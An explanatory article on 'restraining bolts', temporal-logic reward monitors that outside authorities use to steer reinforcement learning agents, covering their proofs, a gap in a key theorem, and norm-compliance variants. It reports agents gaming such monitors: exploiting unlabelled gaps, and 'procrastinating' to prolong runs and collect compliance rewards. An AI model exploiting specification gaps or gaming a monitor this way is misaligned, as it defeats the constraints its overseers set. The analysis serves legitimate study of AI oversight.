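# Can symbolic external restraints govern highly capable learning agents?

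## What is a restraining bolt, and what is in dispute?

A restraining bolt is a set of rules for steering a machine that learns by trial and error. The rules describe how events may unfold over time, and each carries a reward or a penalty. They come from an authority other than the machine's designer, such as an owner, a regulator or the host of a party. The machine receives the extra rewards and penalties while it practises, without ever reading the rules, and its behaviour shifts towards what the rules favour.

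The name "restraining bolt" comes from Star Wars. The films' official databank describes a small cylinder that "restricts a droid's actions when connected to its systems", and handheld "callers" that make the droid stop and report to its master (*Restraining Bolt* entry). Four computer scientists at Sapienza University of Rome, Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, borrowed the name for a problem in artificial intelligence. They released a preprint in 2018 and gave the full account in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the planning conference ICAPS. They tried their bolts on video games and simulated robots, but did not test the larger question of whether such a device could govern agents far better than its designers at finding high-scoring behaviour.

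### Reinforcement learning and the cocktail-party robot

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it learns behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can tell apart), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. The agent starts out knowing only the states and actions and has to discover the rest by acting. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

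A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action in each state. The value of a policy at a state s is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for about a third as much if it comes ten steps later. An optimal policy has the highest value the process allows. Because history does not matter, at least one optimal policy depends only on the present state.

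The standard example in work on bolts is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a cocktail party. De Giacomo and colleagues devised it, and *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, describes it more fully. The robot moves on a grid and can serve coke, beer, biscuits and chips. Its state covers its own position and the positions of the items and the people. It can move, pick up items and serve them, holds at most one item at a time, and earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell one kind of guest from another and has no memory of whom it has served. Trained on that reward alone, it learns to take a drink or a snack to any person by the shortest path.

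### Rules about time

Suppose the host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. The robot's own states cannot express this requirement. The robot may bring the same guest a can of coke twice in one evening, and its state would be the same both times, even though the first delivery is right and the second is wrong.

So the host needs fluents, true-or-false propositions whose values can change over time, to describe what the robot cannot perceive: minor₁ (guest 1 is a minor), drink₁ (guest 1 is receiving a drink at this step), alcohol₁ (that drink is alcoholic). The fluents available to the host make up the vocabulary, and one evening's service produces a trace, the finite sequence of their values from the first step to the last. A labelling function determines which fluents are true at each step. It may be a sensor, a program or a classifier; for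 the guests' identity and age, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest a commercial face-recognition service. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) makes the labelling function an explicit part of the bolt's definition.

The language of the rules is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. To the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic it adds operators about time. "Next" (○) requires something to hold at the following step, and "until" (U) requires one thing to hold until another does. From "until" one can define "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). For guest 1, the host's rule about alcohol becomes

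□(minor₁ → ¬alcohol₁)

Read aloud: at every step, if guest 1 is a minor, then guest 1 is not receiving alcohol. The rule about drinks is a little longer:

◇drink₁ ∧ □(drink₁ → ●□¬drink₁)

At some step guest 1 receives a drink, and whenever guest 1 receives a drink, guest 1 receives none at any later step. The filled circle is a weak form of "next" that counts as true when there is no next step. Parties end, and a drink served at the very last moment should not break the rule. (The 2019 paper also allows a richer language, LDLf, which adds regular expressions.)

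A computer can compile any such formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time. The drinks rule needs three states: no drink yet, one drink, and more than one. The machine starts in "no drink yet", advances one state each time drink₁ comes true, and never leaves "more than one". The trace satisfies the formula if and only if the machine ends the evening in "one drink". The current state summarizes the guest's drinking history, which the robot lacked. But De Giacomo and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

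### Two descriptions of one world

Researchers had tied rewards to temporal formulas before 2019. De Giacomo and colleagues added a separation between two parties, the agent and the authority, who describe the world differently. Each state of the world produces one set of features for the agent and another for the authority, and the two sets need not overlap. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short version of the work, describes the agent's features as low-level and subsymbolic and the authority's as high-level and symbolic. At the party, the robot's features are positions on a grid, while the host's are names, ages and a list of who has eaten.

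A classical approach would require somebody to write down how the two descriptions relate, but the bolt does not. The robot's actions change the world, and both descriptions change with it, so the robot can learn the correlation by trial and error. The bolt gives the robot only the extra reward and the current state of each automaton, which the robot treats as additional features of its own state. The fluents stay on the host's side, so the robot can learn that beer at the left-hand table earns no reward without any notion of age. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary learning algorithms can find the best policy for the combined rewards in this arrangement.

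Three of the restraining bolt's four inventors later called it a monitor (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2024). It follows a coarse trace of logical fluents, while the agent observes a finer trace of its environment.

### In what sense the bolt is external

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, a talk with the same title as the later paper, De Giacomo (2018) stressed that a bolt cannot rely on the internals of the agent it controls, and that nobody built the agent with the bolt in mind. The designer and the authority are not aligned, and he saw no reason why they should be. The bolt is therefore external in its vocabulary and authorship. The same bolt can be used on different agents, and an agent can learn under different bolts. However, the authority needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are to scale the bolt's rewards to match. The 2019 paper mentions the choice of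 scale as an important problem but does not address it.

The bolt is much less external in operation. The agent learns a single policy from the sum of the bolt's rewards and the task's rewards, so the finished policy contains no separate restraint that could be removed. Unlike the fictional device, which restricts a droid while connected, the real one changes what the agent learns, and the authority has to retrain the agent to reverse its effect. Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien, who adapted the bolt to social and legal norms, acknowledge in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) that their first version needed retraining to accommodate updated norms.

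### What "govern" could mean

A bolt in the original sense governs an agent by making some behaviour earn more reward. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee compliance, even after training, because an authority may write a rule that no behaviour could satisfy. In a talk, De Giacomo went further, claiming that if the learned policy fails to satisfy the rules, no policy could have. This is too strong as a general claim. Suppose the robot has only beer left to serve a minor, and it earns 10 points for a delivery and 4 for keeping the rule against serving alcohol to minors. It could keep the rule by serving nothing, but the policy that maximises reward serves the beer. The claim holds only if the bolt's rewards outweigh whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule.

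Governing can also mean making an action impossible. A preemptive shield, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) defines it, removes actions that would violate a safety rule from the agent's options at every step, before the agent chooses. Varricchione and colleagues apply this idea to bolts with a preemptive bolt that masks actions and leaves the reward unchanged. As a result, the meaning of the terms has shifted. Alechina (2023), in *Pure Past Action Masking*, uses "restraining bolt" for an automaton that intercepts unsafe actions, which is closer to the bolt in the films than the 2019 device is. Incentives can have the same effect as prevention in the limit. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masks in a chess setting, ends the run and applies a penalty when the agent picks a forbidden move, and shows that as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives such moves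 zero probability. With any finite penalty, the agent may still get more reward by breaking the rule.

On the third meaning, a written rule gives other people a way to check what the agent did, whatever its motives. They can run the recorded trace through the automaton and see whether it ends in an accepting state. This has some appeal because, as Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning, like other black-box methods, lacks transparency about why a policy complies or fails to. But the check is only as good as the labels. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of a rule that any fence must be white and a definition on which a red fence is not white. A state with the labels "fence" and "red fence" then counts as a violation, but if the labelling function misses the fence, the check finds no violation. Checking a policy before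 deployment is harder still, because it requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents, a link between the two descriptions that building the bolt did not require.

These uses of the word differ in practice. If a bolt's reward is too small, it will fail to keep the robot from serving beer to a child, but its formula will still detect every time the robot does.

### The two positions

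The case for symbolic restraints starts from the formula's exact meaning, which does not change as the agent trains further or becomes more capable. The authority can write the formula without understanding how the agent works, which matters more as agents become harder to understand. The obvious alternative is to teach norms by example, but Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan remark that it is not easy to collect enough human demonstrations and make sure they really show legal or ethical conduct. On this view, greater capability even helps, because the proofs about bolts concern optimal policies, and a better learner should come closer to the behaviour they describe. When something goes wrong, the authority can check the agent's trace against the formula and amend the formula.

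The opposing case can accept all of this about formulas and still deny that it settles how the agent will behave. The agent is not penalised for anything that leaves every formula's value unchanged. Suppose the quickest way to deliver a beer to an adult is to set it down beside the child in the next chair. The adult has received one drink, the child none, and no fluent records who picks up the glass. This behaviour is a gap, meaning that the host would object to it but it doesn't change the value of any of the host's formulas. People who write vocabularies by hand cannot list in advance everything they would object to. A learner is under constant optimisation pressure, the tendency to find and keep whatever scores highest, intended or not. A weak robot may stay within the cases the host imagined only because it never discovers any others, but a more capable one will find more of the omissions,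 so on this view the bolt becomes less effective as capability grows.

The closest result to this in the literature on restraining bolts comes from Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, whose agent prolonged its runs to keep collecting rewards for compliance. But the flaw there was in how the bolt rewarded compliance, and a richer vocabulary would not have fixed it.

Nobody seems to have had this argument in print about restraining bolts by name. People who work on bolts criticise one another's reward schemes and guarantees, mostly to build a better bolt, while the doubts about gaps come from writers discussing broader subjects, such as reward functions or formal specifications in general. It is fair to bring the two together because De Giacomo and colleagues place their work among the attempts to provide safety guarantees for learning systems, and they cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a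 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on how such systems go wrong. But not every argument applies to every bolt. An objection to reward functions applies to a bolt that gives rewards but may not apply to one that removes actions, and a guarantee for shields does not cover a bolt that only gives rewards.

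## How does a bolt change what an agent learns, and what is proved about it?

The bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues changes only the agent's reward and the features that the agent observes. It leaves the learning algorithm, the agent's own sensors and its actions unchanged.

### From formulas to rewards

A bolt pairs each of its formulas φ₁, …, φₘ with a reward rᵢ. Before training, a program compiles each formula into its smallest deterministic automaton, in which the current state and the fluent values just read determine the next state.

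One of the test tasks was Breakout, the video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent observes the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball, and it earns a reward for every brick it hits. It does not observe the bricks, but the authority's sensors do. The authority wants the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. For a wall of three columns, the automaton needs five states: no column gone, the first gone, the first two gone, all three gone, and a failure state for any other order.

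Training then repeats one cycle:

1. The agent takes an action a in its state s, and the world changes.
2. The agent's sensors extract its new features s′, and the bolt's sensors extract the new fluent values ℓ′.
3. Each automaton reads ℓ′ and moves from its state qᵢ to qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, ℓ′), where δᵢ is its transition table.
4. The agent receives s′, the new automaton states, and a single number that adds its own reward to the rewards of all formulas whose automata are now in an accepting state:

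R = R_ag(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which qᵢ′ is accepting

The agent therefore learns a policy over combinations (q₁, …, qₘ, s), the product of the automaton states and its own states. In Breakout, this means the paddle can play differently at each stage. With the ball in the same place and moving in the same direction, the paddle can send it to the far left while the first column stands and further right once that column has gone. A policy that depended on s alone would have to make the same move in both cases. The agent does not need to know what the stages mean. In the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), the preprint that preceded the conference paper, the agent receives the automaton states as one integer code. It also cannot tell in advance how an action will move an automaton, and has to learn this by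 acting, as with everything else in its environment.

The product can become very large. Suppose the host of the cocktail party writes three separate rules for each guest: one about drinks (three automaton states), one about snacks (three) and one about alcohol (two, "kept" and "broken"). One guest then contributes 18 combinations, two guests 324, and ten guests about 3.6 trillion, all before multiplying by the number of robot positions. A learner visits only some of these combinations, and a neural network can generalise across similar ones, but the published experiment had two guests.

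The agent receives the reward rᵢ at every step at which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ, so the timing of the reward depends on the form of the rule. An "eventually" rule starts out unsatisfied and brings no reward at first. The rule against serving alcohol to minors holds from the first step, so the robot receives the reward at every step until it breaks the rule. An authority that prefers to give the reward only once can use a special fluent, Done, which becomes true when the run ends, and write the formula so that it is satisfied only then.

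A single late payment makes for slow learning, because the agent rarely stumbles on the whole sequence by chance. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add a technique known as reward shaping. Each automaton state gets a potential Φ(q), which is higher the fewer transitions separate it from an accepting state, and every move from q to q′ earns the agent an extra

γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)

If the potentials in the three-column game are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and γ = 0.999, the agent gains about 1 point as soon as it clears the first column, then loses a thousandth of a point for each step it waits at that stage. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential at the end of a run counts as zero, the extra rewards give no policy an advantage over another. A 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell rests on this reasoning,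 and De Giacomo and colleagues use the theorem to show that shaping doesn't change the optimal policy.

### Theorem 6

In the problem addressed by Theorem 6, the main result of the 2019 paper, the agent must find the policy with the highest expected sum of task rewards and bolt rewards, and it may use the whole history of its own features and the automaton states. According to the theorem, this problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning over the pairs (q, s), where q stands for all the automaton states together. An optimal policy for the reduced problem is optimal for the original one. If that is right, standard methods such as Q-learning and Sarsa, which assume that history does not matter, are enough, and no new algorithm is needed.

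The proof begins with an imaginary observer who can see both descriptions of the world, s and ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the effect of an action on this pair depends only on the pair and the action. They call the assumption loose, since one can always add fluents to ℓ until it holds. This assumption makes the dynamics Markovian, but the bolt's rewards still depend on the past. Adding the automaton states makes the rewards Markovian too, because q records everything about the past that the formulas depend on. Ronen Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi showed in 2018 that every policy in the enlarged process, with states (q, s, ℓ), has an equivalent in the original one that earns the same rewards.

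What remains is to get rid of ℓ, which the agent cannot see. The proof uses the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R + γv(q′, s′, ℓ′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and a is the action that the policy picks. The reward R does not depend on ℓ. The next automaton state q′ depends on q and the new fluents ℓ′, but not on the old fluents ℓ. From this, De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that ℓ can also be dropped from the transition probabilities. The value is then the same for every ℓ, and the equation reduces to one over (q, s), the Bellman equation of the reduced problem. The separation between the agent's description and the authority's depends entirely on this step.

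### The experiments

Besides Breakout and the cocktail party, the 2019 paper has experiments on Sapientino, an educational game for children aged five to eight. A small robot moves over a 5 × 7 grid and beeps to signal that it has visited a cell. Seven colours have three cells each. One bolt requires the robot to visit at least two cells of every colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and another requires all three. The preprint adds a Minecraft-like grid on which the robot collects resources and uses tools to complete ten tasks. This experiment uses the same state representation for the robot as Sapientino, but different actions and a different bolt.

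| Task | Agent | Size | Training time | Complete score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | moves and fires | 4 × 6 bricks | 5 minutes | every column, left to right |
| Breakout | moves only | 4 × 5 bricks | 1 hour | every column, left to right |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | moves in four directions | 5 × 7 cells | 3 minutes | 14 visits |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | turns, then drives | 5 × 7 cells | 1 hour | 21 visits |
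| Cocktail party | serving robot | 2 guests | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries |
| Minecraft | moves in four directions | grid | 5 minutes | 10 tasks |
| Minecraft | turns, then drives | grid | 15 minutes | 10 tasks |

At the party, the robot took about one minute of training to settle on a policy that kept the rules. All the agents used a version of Sarsa, an algorithm that stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and corrects it using the rewards that follow. Each correction used up to a hundred steps of reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward a hundred steps away kept about 90 per cent of its value. The exploration rate was 0.2, so roughly one action in five was random. Training times were short even though the programs ran on a single thread in unoptimised Python.

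De Giacomo and colleagues chose each limit so that the agent would always find a policy consistent with the specification, so the times are not success rates. They note that these policies are in general not optimal. The experiments show that ordinary learners can learn temporal rules about things they do not observe, at least in small worlds, but the experiments do not test Theorem 6, which is about optimal policies.

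The set-up also helped the bolt, because a run ended as soon as the agent satisfied the formula, used up its allowance of actions, or reached a failure state from which it could no longer satisfy any formula. If the party robot served beer to a minor, it would lose both the bolt's reward and whatever it could have earned from the remaining deliveries. In a world that carries on after a violation, only the loss of the bolt's reward would deter the agent.

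*Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a follow-up by De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues for the 2020 ICAPS conference, does without the hand-written formula, though the researchers still supplied the fluents. An expert agent plays an easy version of a game, the bolt's sensors record its runs as traces of fluents, and the expert marks each run as good or bad. A standard learning algorithm then builds an automaton that accepts the good traces and rejects the bad ones. This automaton becomes the bolt for a second agent with different actions. In Breakout, the expert could only fire at the bricks and the learner could only hit the ball, yet the learner acquired the same left-to-right order. According to the experiments page, *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the researchers checked the result by running the learner's behaviour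 through the automaton of the original formula, because the learned automaton was typically close to the original but not identical.

### The limits the inventors state

One limit is that the agent can break the rules any number of times during training, and because a fifth of its actions are random, it is bound to break some. Another is that, unlike the work on shields, the method doesn't guarantee compliance after training, though De Giacomo and colleagues expect that a policy with enough training will satisfy the specification when it runs in the real world.

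That expectation depends on the simulator, because the agent learns in simulation, with virtual versions of the bolt's sensors. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces every development in the world that matters for the task and its rules. For the party, they built an abstract simulation from the known map of the room and the places where people sat. If an authority forgot to simulate guests who swap seats, the agent would learn its policy without any training on that case.

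The inventors also leave open how large the bolt's rewards should be. Training does not require a model linking actions to fluents, but an authority would need one to prove that a finished policy obeys the rules. It could then use model checking, an automatic search through all the behaviours that the model allows.

### A gap in the proof

The step that removes ℓ does not follow from the reason given for it. The transition probability splits into two parts. For any q′ that equals δ(q, ℓ′),

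P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a)

and for any other q′ it is zero. The requirement on q′ indeed makes no mention of the old fluents ℓ. But the probability on the right-hand side does, and in general it depends on them. A guest who is a minor at this step will be a minor at the next one. If the robot hands over a beer, the chance that the alcohol rule ends up broken depends on a fluent that appears neither in the robot's features nor in the state of the automaton, which reads "kept" for adults and children alike until the damage is done.

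The step becomes valid if we add the condition that, once q, s and the action are fixed, the probabilities of the next q′ and s′ do not depend on the hidden fluents. The agent's features and the automaton states then together contain everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing the fluents, and the rest of the proof holds.

The three tasks in the 2019 paper differ in whether they meet this condition. Sapientino meets it because the coloured cells don't move, so the robot's position determines the colour, and the beep is the robot's own action. The cocktail party also meets it, because the guests sit at known positions. If guest 1 is always the child at the left-hand table, the robot, which knows where the tables are, has all the information about age that it needs.

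Strictly speaking, Breakout fails the condition. Where the ball goes next depends on whether there is a brick in its path, but the agent's features do not include the bricks, and the automaton records only which columns are gone. Learning is therefore not guaranteed, but it may still succeed, as it did here. The game is deterministic in the follow-up's implementation, so the same moves from the same start always leave the same bricks standing, and a fixed policy can work without information about them.

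### Beer, coke and an unseen age

A small example, with made-up numbers and not taken from any of the papers, shows what can go wrong. In each run, one guest comes to the bar, and half the time the guest is a minor. The robot serves either a beer, which earns it 10 points from its designer, or a coke, which earns it 6. The host's bolt gives the robot r more points at the end of the run if it has not served alcohol to a minor.

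Suppose first that the robot can see the guest's age. It serves an adult beer, since the bolt gives it r for either drink. With a minor, it gets 10 points for serving beer and 6 + r for serving coke, so it complies if r is above 4.

Now suppose the robot cannot see the guest's age, so it has to treat everyone alike. Serving everyone beer earns 10 points, plus r in half of the runs, for an average of 10 + r/2. Serving everyone Coke earns 6 + r. Coke is better only if r/2 exceeds 4, so r must exceed 8.

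| Policy | Average total | At r = 6 | Runs in which the robot keeps the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer for adults, coke for minors (requires seeing age) | 8 + r | 14 | all |
| Beer for everyone | 10 + r/2 | 13 | half |
| Coke for everyone | 6 + r | 12 | all |

At r = 6, the best policy for the robot that cannot see age is to serve beer to everyone, which breaks the rule in half of the runs. Choosing between the two drinks at random doesn't help, because the average reward then lies between 12 and 13. A penalty of r for each violation would lead to the same choice as a reward of r for compliance.

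The example contradicts the proof. Under the policy of serving beer to everyone, the value of the situation before serving is 16 if the guest is an adult and 10 if a minor, even though the robot's features and the automaton's state are the same in both cases. The proof requires these two values to be equal.

It also counts against the slides of the 2018 talk, in which De Giacomo and colleagues ask what relationship between the agent's features and the bolt's is necessary for learning an optimal policy, and answer "None!" The talk claims that if the learned policy breaks a rule, no policy could have kept it. That is false here, even though the bolt's reward is larger than the 4 points the robot gains by serving a minor beer. Serving everyone Coke would keep the rule in every run, but in half of the runs the robot would lose 4 points by not serving beer and get nothing in return, and it cannot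 tell which runs those are.

The preprint is inconsistent on the same point. De Giacomo and colleagues concede there that hiding the fluents from the agent may rule out policies with a better reward. This happens in the example, where seeing the guest's age raises the best average from 13 to 14. But in their proof sketch they state that hidden fluents never affect the value of a state, and if that were true, no such better policies could exist. They also claim in the preprint that an optimal policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formulas. The example refutes this claim, and they dropped it from the 2019 paper.

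The reward the host must offer also depends on how rare the protected case is and whether the robot can recognise it. If a fraction m of the guests are minors, a robot that cannot see age complies only when r exceeds 4/m. With one minor in a hundred guests, the host would have to offer more than 400 points, even though the robot's own rewards are 6 and 10. Knowing the order of magnitude of those rewards is therefore not enough to set r. At that level, the robot complies by refusing beer to the 99 adults as well.

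In this example, better optimisation makes compliance worse. A robot that picked drinks at random would break the rule in a quarter of the runs, and one that had found the best policy available to it would break it in half. Better perception improves compliance. If the robot had a camera good enough to judge age and r stayed at 6, the best policy would keep the rule every time. Whether more capable learners come closer to the behaviour described by the proofs therefore depends on which capability improves.

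### When the theorem itself fails

So far, the example shows a flaw only in the proof. Theorem 6 guarantees only the best policy among those that use what the agent can observe, and at r = 6 "beer for everyone" is the best of these. A small change to the example makes the theorem's conclusion false too.

Suppose guests enter through one of two doors before coming to the bar, with minors always using the left door and adults the right. The robot sees which door opens, but it can only choose a drink once the guest is at the bar, and by then its features no longer show the door. A robot that remembered the door could serve coke to guests from the left and beer to guests from the right, for an average of 14 points at r = 6. The original problem allows this policy because the agent can use its whole history. In the reduced problem, the policy can depend only on the pair (q, s), which is the same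 for every guest at the bar, so the best policy is to serve everyone beer, for an average of 13 points. Learning on the reduced problem therefore misses the better policy, which in this example is also the one that keeps the rule.

When the condition fails, the reduced problem's transition probabilities can also change as the agent learns. They are averages over the hidden fluents, and the weights can depend on how the agent has behaved so far. For example, a robot that has learned to linger near the left-hand door meets more children than one that has not. The standard proofs that Q-learning finds an optimal policy assume that these probabilities are fixed.

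### Whether later work states the condition

The inventors' follow-ups do not supply the missing condition. In the 2020 short version, De Giacomo and colleagues repeat that the agent can learn to conform "under general circumstances". They come a little closer in their poster on imitation learning, where the expert and the learner may have different observations and actions "as long as they allow to solve the task", with no explicit mapping between them. The accompanying experiments page notes that some relationship between the two agents' actions is necessary in practice, though it can be loose and unstated. Neither remark concerns the effect of hidden fluents on what happens next. Being able to solve the task is also a weaker requirement than the missing condition, and the robot at the bar meets it because it can keep the rule by serving coke.

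*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) does state a condition, for a close relative of the bolt called a reward machine. A reward machine is an automaton that reads labels describing events and determines the agent's reward according to the automaton's current state. The paper treats the case in which the agent only partially observes the world. It defines a perfect reward machine as one whose states, together with the current observation, make the environment Markovian, so that nothing else in the agent's history improves predictions of the next observation and reward. It proves that an optimal policy for a perfect reward machine is also optimal for the original, partially observed problem. Bolts need a theorem of this kind, with its assumption stated, in which the agent's features serve as the observation and the bolt's automaton states serve as the reward machine's states.

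Not every automaton restores the Markov property. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a later example, in which an agent is in a corridor outside a locked room. Moving up takes the agent into the room only if it has picked up the key, but the observation is the same either way. An automaton that tracks the key restores the Markov property. The automaton in the two-door example does not, because the authority's formula is about minors and alcohol and nothing in it makes the automaton track a door.

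*Learning Reward Machines* also proves that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can arrive at only finitely many belief states, where a belief state assigns a probability to each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed so far. But the authority can build this machine only if it has the right labels. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that whether a reward machine is perfect for a given environment depends on the choice of labelling function.

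Even a perfect machine would not have made the robot obey the alcohol rule in the first version of the example. With no doors to remember, nothing in the robot's history helps it predict a guest's age, so the automaton for the rule already meets the definition. The theorem then guarantees that no policy with the same observations earns more than 13 points at r = 6, but it does not guarantee that the robot follows the rule.

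The definition of a bolt allows a remedy. The host can add a formula that carries zero reward and is satisfied exactly when minor₁ is true at the latest step. Its automaton has two states and copies the fluent. Because the agent receives every automaton's state, the robot now has an extra bit that distinguishes minors from adults before it serves, even if it cannot interpret that bit, and the reward needed for compliance falls from above 8 to above 4. But the remedy gives up some of the separation that made the bolt attractive. To choose which fluents to pass on, the host must know which ones the robot's own features fail to reveal, and that again requires some model of how the two descriptions are related.

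## How well do bolts teach agents to follow norms?

The host's rules at the cocktail party are plain constraints that an evening either satisfies or doesn't. Laws, manners and moral rules are harder to state this way, because people break them, excuse some breaches, and have further rules for what to do after a breach. In 2024 Neufeld and colleagues redesigned the bolt for such rules. Their group at TU Wien has since extended it to ranked norms and to agents that run on neural networks.

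### What makes a norm different

A norm describes ideal behaviour, whether or not anybody follows it. It can have exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, mentions the rule that a driver may not proceed at a red light, and the permission to turn right at one if it is safe. The permission overrides the prohibition only for safe right turns. Norms can also conflict, as when a parent has to choose between keeping to the speed limit and getting a dying child to hospital.

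Logicians have had particular trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when somebody has violated another norm. Neufeld and Ciabattoni's article for general readers, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, gives the example of a driver who must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front.

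LTLf has no formula for "obligatory". It can only describe what happens, and an authority that joins its norms into one long description can lose some of them. The travelling merchant, a small grid game that the TU Wien group uses as its standard test, shows how. The merchant collects wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. On some squares bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, hand over its goods by unloading them, or try to escape, which in these experiments always fails. Suppose the merchant must stay out of dangerous squares, and must unload if bandits attack it in one. As a single formula, this reads

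□¬danger ∧ □(danger ∧ attack → unload)

If the merchant never enters a dangerous square, the second half of the formula is automatically true. If it does enter one, the first half is false, which makes the whole formula false whatever the merchant does next. The formula is therefore equivalent to □¬danger (never be in a dangerous square), and a merchant that has already met the bandits gains nothing by unloading. A bolt avoids this problem because each norm has its own formula and its own number of points, so the merchant can lose points for entering the square and more points for fighting.

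### Why paying for compliance backfires

Most norms are conditional, which causes problems for a bolt that rewards compliance. For example, cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the bolt rewards the car at every step when no pedestrian is at a crossing. The car can therefore collect more reward by prolonging its journey. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents do this in their experiments and get stuck in cycles, a failure they call procrastination.

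They also worked through an example in which no size of reward helps. The merchant stands on a square with bandits, and ahead of it are a rock with ore and a tree. It earns 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells. The authority forbids cutting wood and pays r points for every step of compliance. The merchant can leave the wood and sell the ore, or sell both, or stay with the bandits, trying to escape, until the run ends after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points. At γ = 0.9, their formulas give these totals:

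| Policy | Total | r = 50 | r = 80 | r = 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the wood, sell the ore | 75.4 + 6.51r | 401 | 596 | 792 |
| Sell both wood and ore | 143.0 + 5.86r | 436 | 612 | 787 |
| Stay with the bandits | 7.94r − 10.3 | 387 | 625 | 863 |

The merchant prefers leaving the wood to cutting it only if the reward r is above 103.1, but it prefers making the journey to staying put only if r is below 60.0. No value of r therefore gets it to both follow the rule and carry out its task.

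The example understates the loss from cutting wood. It deducts the reward for a single step, but the original bolt permanently stops giving rewards once the agent breaks an "always" rule. With that correction, the lawful journey is the best of the three policies for any r between about 22 and 60. But the example omits a fourth policy, in which the merchant wastes some steps with the bandits before making its delivery. Each wasted step brings another reward, and delay increases the total at any r above about 21.6. No value of r therefore produces prompt, lawful delivery even after the correction, although the thresholds of 21.6 and 22 are very close.

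The 2024 remedy is to penalize violations instead of rewarding compliance. A normative bolt describes a violation and subtracts r points when it occurs. The three totals become 75.4 for leaving the wood uncut, 143.0 − 0.66r for cutting it, and −10.3 for staying with the bandits. Any penalty above 103.1, however large, makes the lawful journey best.

Switching from rewards for compliance to penalties for violations helps only where the agent can influence the length of its run. In the example as published, rewarding each compliant step with r is equivalent to giving r at every step and subtracting r at each violation. The total given across all steps depends only on the length of the run, so if all runs were equally long, rewards and penalties would rank the policies identically.

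The idea has a precedent in philosophy. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed to analyse "it is obligatory that α" as the claim that failing to do α brings a sanction, and the normative bolt replaces that sanction with a number.

### Formulas for violations

An obligation to do α when β holds is written O(α|β), and a prohibition on α is an obligation to do ¬α. Some obligations also have a deadline δ. Neufeld and colleagues give a violation formula for each kind:

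| Obligation | What it requires | Violation formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | α at any step at which β holds | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | once β holds, α at every step until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement | once β holds, α at least once before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

The duty to unload during an attack is a simple obligation. A speed limit that applies from one road sign to the next is a maintenance obligation, and its violation formula becomes true if the driver exceeds the limit before the second sign. An example of an achievement obligation is that the merchant must visit the market before sunset after leaving home. The merchant violates this obligation if it is at home at some step and does not reach the market between then and sunset. If the run ends before sunset, the violation formula stays false and the merchant is not penalized.

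A permission has its own formula, with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points whenever it cut wood, but gained 100 points if it was carrying no wood at the time. The merchant cut wood exactly once.

An "eventually" formula, once true, stays true for the rest of the run, so the bolt would keep subtracting points after the merchant had stopped misbehaving. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. It returns to its starting state for simple and achievement obligations, but for maintenance obligations it returns to the state just before the violation, because the duty is still in force and the agent can violate it again at the next step.

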